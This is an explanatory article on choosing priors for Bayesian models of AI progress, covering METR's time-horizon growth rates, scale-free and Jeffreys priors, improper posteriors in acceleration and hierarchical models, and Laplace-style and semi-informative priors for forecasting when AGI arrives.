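# Choosing priors for rate and growth parameters in Bayesian models of AI progress

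## What do these models estimate, and what does a prior add?

Forecasts of AI progress come from statistical models with a few unknown numbers. Bayesian statistics describes each unknown number by a probability distribution. The modeller chooses a distribution called the prior before looking at the data, then uses the data to update it into another, called the posterior. With many measurements, most priors have little effect on the posterior, but AI forecasters have few measurements. The best-known series comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, and its January 2026 edition contained eleven AI systems that had each been the most capable of their time. With so few points, two modellers can accept all the same measurements and still forecast different dates because they started from different priors.

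### Rates, growth and acceleration

An event rate, written λ, is the expected number of events per unit of time or effort. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) models AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) this way. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate λ for each hour that the task would take a person. It then completes a t-hour task with probability e^(−λt), and succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln 2 / λ. For GPT-5, METR puts that length at 214 minutes, so λ is about 0.19 failures an hour. A constant rate implies that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the 50% length, but METR found it four to six times shorter in its first paper on the subject. A rate that differs from task to task would fit better.

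A growth rate, g, is the slope of the logarithm of a quantity against time. Most of the literature uses the growth of METR's time horizon as an example. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

An acceleration parameter describes whether the growth rate itself rises or falls. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes one called "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR warns that this parameter alone can move the model's predicted date for the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on the parameter.

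### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method for METR. It has three steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. The original 170 tasks ran from one second to 30 hours, and where no usable human time existed the researchers estimated one.
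2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. A logistic curve then relates success to task length: p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.
3. A straight line through log h against release date gives the trend. Its slope is the growth rate.

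Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first two steps don't use release dates. The exponential trend METR found in the horizons is therefore not a product of the curve-fitting. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, not how long an AI system can work unattended.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) for models released between 2019 and early 2025. They trusted this slope more than the horizon of any single model. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which shifts the line up but barely changes its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) found similar stability in a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed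 by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### From doubling times to growth rates

A doubling time T and a growth rate g describe the same slope, and g = ln 2 / T. For a doubling time of 131 days, or 0.359 years, g is 0.693 / 0.359 = 1.93 log units a year. One log unit is a factor of e, about 2.72, so the quantity grows by a factor of e^1.93, or about 7, each year.

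In January 2026, METR re-estimated its horizons on a larger suite of 228 tasks and published a doubling time for each of three windows of data. The last two columns convert the doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth rate (log units a year) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.84 | 17 |

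Over two years, a doubling time of 131 days gives growth by a factor of 48, while one of 89 days gives a factor of nearly 300.

METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 2023 figure but none for the 2024 figure. Kwa and colleagues had already put little confidence in a trend from 2024 onwards, which rested on seven models in their data. Anyone who picks the 2024 window is in effect making a strong prior judgement that growth before 2024 carries no information about growth now. Using the full series assumes that one growth rate held throughout.

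A growth rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models on METR's suite and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, though they suspected that the time estimates for the easier repairs were too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the suite used for the table. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated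 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Updating a prior on a straight line

METR's third step makes a convenient small example. Write the line as

log hᵢ = a + g·tᵢ + eᵢ

where tᵢ is now the release date of model i, hᵢ its horizon, and eᵢ the scatter around the line. The likelihood is the probability of the observed horizons for each candidate value of a and g. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior.

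When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is their weighted average, with weights of one over the variance. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time corresponds to growth rates of 1.57 to 2.36 per year, which is roughly a normal likelihood centred on 1.93 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose a forecaster expected one doubling a year before seeing the data, and had a prior centred on 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are then 25 for the data and 4 for the prior, so the posterior is centred on 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.19. That centre corresponds to a doubling time of 144 days, within two weeks of METR's 131, even though the prior was centred two and a half of its standard deviations away from the data. If the likelihood's standard deviation were twice as large, the same prior would give a doubling time of 175 days.

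The prior in this example is only one of many that a modeller could write down, and the following terms describe the main options.

- A proper prior is a probability distribution, with a total mass of one.
- An improper prior has infinite total mass, like a constant density over all growth rates from minus to plus infinity, and so is not a probability distribution.
- A scale-free prior is proportional to 1/θ, which puts equal mass on every doubling of θ and keeps its form when the unit of θ changes; it is improper unless the modeller cuts it off at both ends.
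- A bounded prior gives zero probability to values outside a stated range, for example growth rates below 0 or above 4 log units a year.
- An informative prior favours some values on the strength of outside evidence or judgement, as the one-doubling-a-year prior does.

These labels overlap. A scale-free prior with two cut-offs is proper and bounded, and an informative prior may or may not have bounds. An improper prior can still be useful. In the example, a constant density for g gives a posterior with the same shape as the likelihood, centred on 131 days.

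Models that nobody presents as Bayesian can also contain priors. Until March 2026, METR fitted its logistic curves with a penalty on β², the squared steepness. This penalty gives the same best estimate as a normal prior for β centred on zero, so it made every curve too shallow. METR considered the penalty a mistake and reported that removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty affected recent models more because they succeed on most of the suite, which leaves few tasks to determine the upper end of their curves. The same analysis also tested a penalty that pulled each model's steepness towards the average of all models instead of towards zero. Predictions on held-out tasks kept improving as the pull grew stronger, up to the point where every model shared one value. The problem with the original penalty was therefore its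 centre at zero rather than its strength.

### Updating and sampling are different things

Many forecasts come from simulation, and readers can easily mistake a simulated spread of dates for a posterior. A Monte Carlo model, in the sense used here, draws its inputs at random from distributions the modeller has chosen, runs a calculation for each draw, and collects the results. It has no likelihood, so no measurement can make a drawn value less probable, and the results depend only on the prior and the calculation.

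METR's January estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. AI systems would need almost exactly five more doublings to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If a modeller draws the doubling time uniformly between 3 and 12 months, the wait is uniform between 15 and 60 months. Even ten thousand draws only multiply the assumed doubling time by five. If the modeller keeps that range as the prior and adds a likelihood based on METR's doubling time of 107 to 161 days, most of the probability falls on waits of about 18 to 26 months.

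Random draws alone do not show which sort of model produced a forecast. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a Bayesian model to METR's task results and takes the forecasts from random draws from the posterior. Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times to see how far the one-month date would move. In both cases the measurements affect the spread of the results. The question to ask about each input to a simulated forecast is whether any data could have ruled out the values the modeller drew.

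Sampling from assumed distributions is reasonable where no measurements exist. The reader can see what follows from the assumptions, and anyone who disputes the forecast then has to dispute the inputs.

### Why the prior matters more for acceleration than for speed

Adding a term ½·b·t² to the straight line lets the growth rate change by b each year. The data must then determine both the average slope and the change in slope, and they determine the change much less precisely. For eleven evenly spaced models with independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the change in growth rate between the first model and the last is about seven times that of the average slope.

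Applying this to the example gives only rough figures, because METR's interval reflects errors that models share. With a standard error of 0.20 on the slope, the change in growth rate over the window has a standard error of about 1.4 log units a year. If both parameters have a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, the data supply 86% of the weight in the posterior for the slope but only 11% for the change in growth rate. Even if the best fit showed that the growth rate had risen by 2 log units a year since 2023, which is more than the average rate itself, a prior centred on no change would shrink that rise to 0.2.

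The difference is larger in a forecast, because the bend's effect grows with the square of time. The January models span about 2.7 years. Three years after the last of them, a change of one standard error in the slope, g, changes the predicted horizon by a factor of about 2.4, while the same change in the bend, b, changes it by a factor of about 120. More years of data would improve the estimate of b faster, though it starts out much less precise. If new models keep arriving at the same pace, doubling the length of the series makes the standard error nearly three times smaller for g and nearly six times smaller for b.

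Moss's results show the same imbalance on the real task data. With a straight-line trend, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's 131 days even though the two statistical models differ in several ways. Moss also tried an extreme alternative, a curve in which ability goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so for that parameter the Bayesian update gave little more than Monte Carlo draws from the prior would have.

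Measurement error makes a bend in the trend even harder to detect at the recent end of the series, where it would otherwise show most clearly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The human times are also least reliable at this end, since only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had a measured human time. If the estimates for the other 26 are systematically too long or too short, the error looks like acceleration or hides it.

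A different kind of data can narrow the question somewhat. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access to unpublished results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's own index gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR added that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, so part of the measured acceleration may be a return to an older rate.

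## Where does the scale-free prior come from, and when does it fail to give a posterior?

A modeller who knows little about a parameter may want a prior that adds as little information as possible. For a positive quantity, such as an event rate or a doubling time, the usual candidate is the scale-free prior, with density proportional to 1/θ. There is a good argument for this prior, and it works well in many problems, but for a growth slope it gives no posterior. This failure is harmless when the slope is well measured, but for an acceleration parameter it can change the forecast.

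### Deriving 1/θ from a change of unit

The physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the consistency requirement that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. One of his examples is a process in which events occur at an unknown rate λ. Two observers time it with watches that run at different speeds, so one reads an interval as t and the other reads it as t′, where t = q·t′. Both see the same events, so their rates satisfy λt = λ′t′, which gives λ′ = qλ. The prior then follows in three steps.

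1. The observers must give the same probability to the same physical range of rates. If their priors are f and k, then f(λ) = q·k(qλ).
2. Neither observer knows anything about the time scale of the process. They are in the same state of knowledge, so f and k are the same function, and f(λ) = q·f(qλ).
3. This holds for every q. Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the prior is proportional to 1/λ.

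Any prior other than the scale-free one would have a different shape in days than in years, which would mean that the observers knew something about the time scale.

The same prior is flat in φ = ln θ, because dθ/θ = dφ. The mass between two values a and b of θ is ln(b/a), which depends only on their ratio. A growth rate g and its doubling time T = ln 2 / g get matching priors, because ln T is a constant minus ln g, so a density that is flat in ln g is also flat in ln T. By contrast, a density that is constant in g puts twice as much mass on doubling times of 3 to 6 months as on doubling times of 6 to 12 months.

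Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, had recommended the 1/σ rule for positive parameters decades before Jaynes. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) explains that he valued the rule because it keeps its form for any power of σ, including the reciprocal. Physicists need this because some experiments measure the charge of an electron and others measure its square. Other transformations that keep a parameter positive change the form.

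The prior is also a strong assumption, because it gives every factor of ten the same mass, ln 10, without limit in either direction. A doubling time between 1 and 10 years gets as much weight as one between 1 and 10 nanoseconds, or between 1 billion and 10 billion years. The total mass is infinite, so any range with finite mass has a zero share of it. Jeffreys accepted this, arguing that zero probability does not mean impossibility. Robert and colleagues think the paradox comes from treating an infinite measure as a probability distribution.

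Jaynes considered complete ignorance an idealisation. No earthly problem stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so his argument for the scale-free prior applies only over the range about which the modeller is ignorant. On this view, a realistic scale-free prior has a cut-off at each end, and the version without cut-offs is a convenience that should not change the answer.

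### Where the prior works

With enough data, these priors give results that statisticians of other schools already accept. For n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, Jeffreys combined a prior of 1/σ for σ with a constant density for μ. The posterior for μ is then a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the sample mean, and its intervals match the standard confidence intervals. Jaynes found nearly the same agreement for an unknown probability of success, using a prior he derived by a related argument. Jeffreys's rule of thumb was that an ordinary change of prior matters about as much as one extra observation.

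The 1/σ prior still needs a minimum amount of data to give a proper posterior. With a single measurement, the posterior for the mean is improper, because one measurement carries no information about spread. Jeffreys thought the solution "degenerates in the right way", but Robert and colleagues call this conclusion delicate without a more formal argument.

The problem goes away with two or more differing measurements because σ is a scale parameter, so the scatter of the data shrinks in proportion to it. As σ approaches zero, differing measurements become practically impossible, and the likelihood falls to zero much faster than 1/σ rises. The problem also goes away for an event rate once at least one event has occurred. Jaynes stressed that the justification for 1/θ is that θ is a scale parameter, and that being positive is not enough. A growth slope is positive in most models of AI progress,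 but it is not a scale parameter in the usual likelihood.

### A positive growth slope

Suppose that the estimated slope ĝ equals the true slope g plus a normal error with standard deviation s. The likelihood is

exp(−(ĝ − g)² / 2s²)

A larger g shifts the distribution of possible estimates without stretching it, so g is a location parameter. At g = 0 the likelihood equals exp(−z²/2), where z = ĝ/s is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. The likelihood can be very small but is never zero, because noise alone can produce any estimated slope.

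Close to zero, then, the product of prior and likelihood is a positive constant times 1/g. Its integral from ε to a small value δ is roughly exp(−z²/2)·ln(δ/ε), which grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The product therefore cannot be rescaled to integrate to one, and the posterior is improper. More data make exp(−z²/2) smaller, but the integral is still infinite.

If the slope is well measured, nobody would notice that the posterior is improper. METR's series since 2023 has a slope of 1.93 log units a year with a standard error of about 0.20, so z is about 9.7 and the likelihood at zero is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ of its peak. The region near zero would hold as much mass as the peak only if the lower cut-off were a decimal with some 19 billion billion zeros after the point, and double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴. Anyone who fits the model on a computer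 will see a bell-shaped curve centred about a tenth of a standard error below the estimate, which changes the doubling time from 131 days to 133. A lower limit of one doubling per century would make the posterior proper without changing that curve.

Jeffreys himself handled this kind of likelihood differently. For a normal mean known to be positive, he cut off the ordinary posterior at zero, which is equivalent to using a constant prior density over positive values. The more general rule named after him gives the same answer. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, sought a prior that would stay consistent under any change of parameter. As Robert and colleagues describe it, the rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data separate neighbouring values of the parameter. For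 a slope with normal errors of known size, this information is constant, so the prior density for g is constant too. The posterior is then proper, because the mass near zero is finite and the normal curve falls off quickly for large g.

A constant density for the doubling time, over all values up to infinity, would be worse than the scale-free prior because it implies a density proportional to 1/g² for the growth rate g, which rises even faster near zero.

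### An acceleration estimate one standard error above zero

With a series as short as METR's, an acceleration estimate one standard error above zero is a realistic case. The likelihood at zero is then e^(−1/2), or 61% of its peak. Suppose that the modeller allows only positive acceleration, chooses the scale-free prior, and makes it proper at the lower end with a cut-off at ε standard errors. If x is the acceleration in units of its standard error, the posterior density is proportional to

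(1/x)·exp(−(x − 1)² / 2), for x above ε

The next table gives the results for three cut-offs, with the same data each time.

| Cut-off ε (standard errors) | Posterior share below 0.1 standard errors | Posterior median (standard errors) | Posterior share above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35% | 0.23 | 19% |
| 0.0001 | 62% | 0.03 | 11% |
| 0.00000001 | 79% | 0.0003 | 6% |

An acceleration below 0.1 standard errors is close to none. For METR's series, with a standard error of about 1.4 log units a year, it means the growth rate has risen by less than 0.14 log units a year since 2023. A modeller using the first cut-off would report about one chance in three that growth is practically exponential, and one using the third would report almost four in five, even though both cut-offs look close enough to zero to be harmless. Lowering the cut-off by each further factor of ten adds the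 same amount of mass near zero, so the share keeps rising towards 100%.

For comparison, a constant density over positive accelerations needs no cut-off here, and puts 3% of the posterior below 0.1 standard errors and 59% above the estimate. Stronger evidence reduces the dependence on ε only gradually. With an estimate three standard errors above zero, which most researchers would consider a clear finding, the three cut-offs still put about 3%, 8% and 16% of the posterior below 0.1 standard errors.

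Jaynes would set the cut-off from real knowledge. That works for the growth rate of the time horizon, since nobody seriously thinks the horizon doubles only once a century. It is much harder for acceleration, because zero acceleration is ordinary exponential growth, one of the main hypotheses under discussion, and there is no smallest plausible value above zero.

A modeller who thinks growth may be exactly exponential can give that possibility an explicit probability. Jeffreys did something similar when he asked whether all members of a population are of one type, and set aside part of the prior for the two extreme answers. The scale-free prior also favours values near zero, but how strongly it does so depends on a cut-off that few readers would think to question.

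### A flat prior on the date of a singularity

Some models of accelerating growth have a finite-time singularity, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. The parameter is then a date, and a constant density over all future dates may look neutral. It fails because dates in the far future fit the data as well as a straight line does. One such curve for the logarithm of the horizon is

log h = a − gτ·ln(1 − t/τ)

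where t is the time since the start of the series and τ the time from the start to the singularity. The growth rate is g at the start and infinite at t = τ. When τ is much longer than the series, the curve is very nearly a + gt + ½(g/τ)t², a straight line with a small acceleration b = g/τ. As τ goes to infinity the curve becomes the straight line itself, and the likelihood settles at whatever value the straight line has. That value is positive, so a constant density over an endless range of dates gives an infinite total.

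This is the same problem as with the growth slope, because a very late singularity means a very small acceleration. For a given g, a constant density in τ corresponds to a density proportional to 1/b² in the acceleration b. A scale-free prior on τ corresponds to a density proportional to 1/b, whose total is also infinite, though it diverges more slowly. A prior that falls off as 1/τ² at late dates corresponds to a constant density for b near zero and gives a finite total.

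A modeller who uses a flat prior has to choose a last possible date for the singularity, and that choice can determine the forecast. Suppose the data rule out every date before 2030 and cannot distinguish a curve with any later date from a straight line. If the prior ends in 2100, the probability of a singularity before 2050 is 20/70, or 29%. It drops to 12% if the prior ends in 2200 and to 2% if it ends in 3000. Moss's fit to METR's task results came close to this, since the posterior for the singularity date hardly differed from the prior.

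### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together and treats them as draws from a common distribution. A model of AI progress might give each AI system its own steepness β and estimate how much β varies between systems. The standard deviation of β across systems is positive and has a unit, so a scale-free prior may seem natural for it.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why the scale-free prior fails for the between-group standard deviation. Even if all groups had the same true value, measurement noise would make their averages differ, so the likelihood stays positive as this standard deviation goes to zero. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the standard deviation therefore gives an improper posterior. If the modeller adds a lower bound, the posterior depends strongly on where the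 bound is.

Hobert and Casella (1996), in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling*, prove a general result for a large family of such models. The scale-free prior can give a posterior when placed on the variance of the measurement error, provided there are enough observations, but never when placed on the variance between groups. This is because only measurement error can explain the scatter of repeated measurements within a group, but it can also explain differences between group averages. σ and a growth slope differ in the same way.

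A constant prior density can give an improper posterior, one whose integral diverges at large parameter values. Gelman finds that a constant density on the between-group standard deviation needs at least three groups for a proper posterior, and one on the variance needs at least four.

The problem is worst when the groups hardly differ, as can happen in AI data. METR's curves predicted held-out tasks best when every system shared the same steepness. This suggests that the spread in steepness between systems is close to zero, where a scale-free prior on the spread puts infinite mass.

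### Why sampling software may not reveal the fault

The posterior of a hierarchical model rarely has a closed form, so researchers draw samples from it. A common method, the Gibbs sampler, updates one parameter at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. These conditional distributions can all be proper even when the joint posterior is not. In Hobert and Casella's two-variable example, x given y is exponential with rate y, and y given x is exponential with rate x. Both are easy to sample, but the joint density would have to be proportional to exp(−xy), whose integral over all positive x and y is infinite.

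To see what a user would notice, they simulated data for seven groups of five observations, with a true between-group variance of 5, and put scale-free priors on both variances. The posterior is improper because it has infinite mass near a between-group variance of zero. The sampler ran for 15,000 steps with no sign of trouble, and histograms of the next 1,000 draws looked reasonable. In another run, started at a between-group variance of 10⁻⁵⁰, the variance fell to about 10⁻¹²² after 20,000 steps but was back among plausible values by one million steps.

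Hobert and Casella name published analyses, including work on animal breeding, that report plausible-looking estimates even though the posterior does not exist. The usual convergence checks do not help, because they test whether a sampler has converged yet, on the assumption that it eventually will. Hobert and Casella also tried checks designed for improper posteriors and found that they worked mainly when the sampler was already visibly behaving abnormally.

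The growth examples show that an improper posterior is hardest to notice when the estimate is far from zero. If an acceleration estimate is one standard error above zero, the likelihood at zero is 61% of its peak, so a sampler will soon drift towards zero and the user may notice. At five standard errors, the likelihood at zero is about four millionths of its peak, so a run of a few thousand draws will probably never reach the region near zero, and its output will look like a sound posterior. The length of the run then in effect sets an unstated lower limit. Hobert and Casella accept that such output may reasonably approximate a posterior with an explicit lower limit, but a user who wants that posterior can put the limit into the model.

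Sampling can still be reliable when the prior is improper. *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* (Román and Hobert, 2012) shows that, for a class of models with improper priors, a condition only slightly stronger than the one for a proper posterior also guarantees valid standard errors for the sampler's estimates. The user has to check this condition before running the sampler.

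Hobert and Casella recommend either proving that the posterior is proper or using proper priors, for which they suggest inverse-gamma distributions with very small parameters. These closely approximate the scale-free prior on a variance. Gelman's results count against that suggestion. In data on test coaching in eight schools, a constant density on the between-school standard deviation gave a posterior spread over values up to about 20 points. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1 concentrated the posterior between about 0.5 and 5, and lowering the parameters to 0.001 made the peak near zero even sharper. Both inverse-gamma priors were proper, but the answer depended on a small number that the modeller had chosen for convenience, as it does on ε in the acceleration example.

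Gelman recommended a constant density on the standard deviation when there are at least about five groups. For fewer groups he preferred a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, with a scale somewhat above the largest value the modeller expects. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports moving away from constant densities and preferring a half-normal prior with a scale of one. All of these priors have finite mass near zero, and the half-Cauchy and half-normal also require the modeller to say what size of variation would be surprising.

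## What prior suits the rate of an event that has not happened yet?

A forecaster estimating when AI will first reach a defined level of general ability has only one observation to use, that AI has not reached it yet. The prior almost entirely determines how much that observation narrows the forecast.

The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which the event is equally likely to occur in every short interval, at an unknown rate λ per year. The probability of seeing nothing for T years is then e^(−λT). A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, with density proportional to

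λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ)

The shape a has no unit, while b is a number of years, and the prior mean of the rate is a/b. T years without the event turn b into b + T and change nothing else, so b works like years of waiting that the modeller adds to the record. The probability that the event occurs within the next t years is

1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a

If b is negligible compared with T, this becomes 1 − (T/(T + t))^a. Most accounts date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which makes T about 70 years. The probability for the next ten years is then 12.5% with a = 1, 6.5% with a = 0.5 and 1.3% with a = 0.1. Setting a = 1 gives a constant density for λ, and a = 0.5 gives the prior that follows from Jeffreys's general rule for a Poisson rate. None of the three priors is based on any knowledge about AI, yet the highest probability is almost ten times the lowest.

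As a goes to zero, the gamma prior turns into the scale-free prior, 1/λ, and the probability of the event goes to zero. That zero is not a usable forecast because the product of the scale-free prior and the likelihood, e^(−λT)/λ, has infinite mass near λ = 0, so no posterior exists. If the event had occurred S times in the T years, the likelihood would gain a factor λ^S and the product would be λ^(S−1)·e^(−λT). This has a finite total when S is at least one, so a single event is enough to give a proper posterior.

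Until then, a modeller who wants the scale-free prior has to cut it off at some minimum rate. The probability of the event in the next ten years is 5.8% if that minimum is one event per thousand years, 1.5% if it is one per million years, and 0.8% if it is one per billion years. The modeller cannot tell from seventy years without the event which minimum is right.

Requiring the same forecast in any unit of time also does not settle the value of a. Jaynes's argument gives 1/λ only because it also fixes the density's constant factor, which cancels when the modeller normalises the posterior. Any prior proportional to a power of λ gives the same forecast in days as in years, so the forecaster needs another reason to choose one power.

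### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

An older approach counts trials instead of time. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He gave the unknown probability of success in each trial a uniform prior between 0 and 1. By the resulting rule of succession, the next trial after S successes in n trials succeeds with probability (S + 1)/(n + 2). This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

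The rule gives inconsistent answers when nothing in the problem defines a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an invented region that has had no earthquake for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a probability of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or 48%, and finer divisions bring the answer closer to one half. They disagree because their priors differ. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake in a ten-year trial makes an earthquake in the first decade 50% likely, while a uniform prior on the chance in a one-year trial makes it 91% likely.

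Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process and the uniform prior with 1/λ. After S events in T years, the probability of no event in the next t years is then (T/(T + t))^S, whatever the unit of time. When S = 0, the formula gives a probability of one that nothing will happen, because the posterior is improper. They offer two fixes. The first keeps Laplace's rule and makes the trials ever shorter. The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which assigns prior probabilities to computer programs according to their length. In their version, the probability that the event comes at step k is proportional to 1/k². Both fixes give t/(T + t) as the probability of the event in the next t years, which is the gamma result with a = 1.

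That agreement is weaker support than it may look, because the two repairs use the same prior in two forms. If λ has a constant density, the waiting time k has a density proportional to 1/k². Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this prior adds a "virtual success" and makes low rates artificially unlikely. They recommend always adding the virtual success, which makes the exponent S + 1, unless the forecaster started the record at the first event. Such a record must contain at least one event, so the first one gives no information about the rate and the exponent stays at S.

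These choices matter much less once a few events have occurred. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the probability of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the three most recent, the earliest of them in 2010, they get 62% with the scale-free prior and 76% with Laplace's rule applied to months. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, they get 56% and 60%, this time applying Laplace's rule to years. The estimates do not converge in this way for an event that has never happened, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. For those cases they point to priors based on background information.

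### Adding an estimate of difficulty

The best-known prior of that kind for AI comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson first applies Laplace's rule to calendar years. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI, so the probability of another 16 years without it is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the same prior implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

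His alternative has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, before any failures. The number of virtual successes, which is the a of the gamma prior, governs how quickly failures lower that chance. The start date fixes when failures begin to count, and the trial definition says what one trial is. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

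1/(N + n/a)

where 1/N is the first-trial probability. Davidson uses a beta distribution here, but when the probabilities are small it is practically the same as a gamma prior with b = aN. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success therefore acts like 300 years of waiting before 1956. The following table applies this to the earlier example of 70 years without the event and ten years to come.

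| Shape a (virtual successes) | b negligible | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The choice of a now matters far less, particularly between 0.5 and 1, the range Davidson prefers. He chose this range by asking how much a run of failures should change a reasonable person's estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 a year and 50 years pass without success. With a = 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers much too large a change. With a = 1 it falls to 1/150, and with a = 10 it barely moves, to 1/105. Sevilla and Erdil consider the general approach solid but would like a more rigorous treatment of this input.

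The start date also has a modest effect, because the forecast depends only on the sum b + T. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if failures count from 1956 and 4.8% if they count from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC would cut the chance to 0.2% if a year of antiquity counted as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights past years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

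### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters most, and it cannot be estimated from data on AGI. Davidson therefore uses reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect, and asks what first-trial probability would suit each group.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | Davidson's view of how informative it is |
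|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
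| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, and his conservative estimate tries to allow for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The figure for technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method, because a method that gave every ambitious project a high chance would predict more breakthroughs per decade than people expect. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

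From these, Davidson settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He considers all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. With calendar years as trials, the range gives probabilities of 1.5% to 8.9% for AGI by 2036, and the central value gives 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual summary of the report, mistakenly lists the first-trial probability as 4%.

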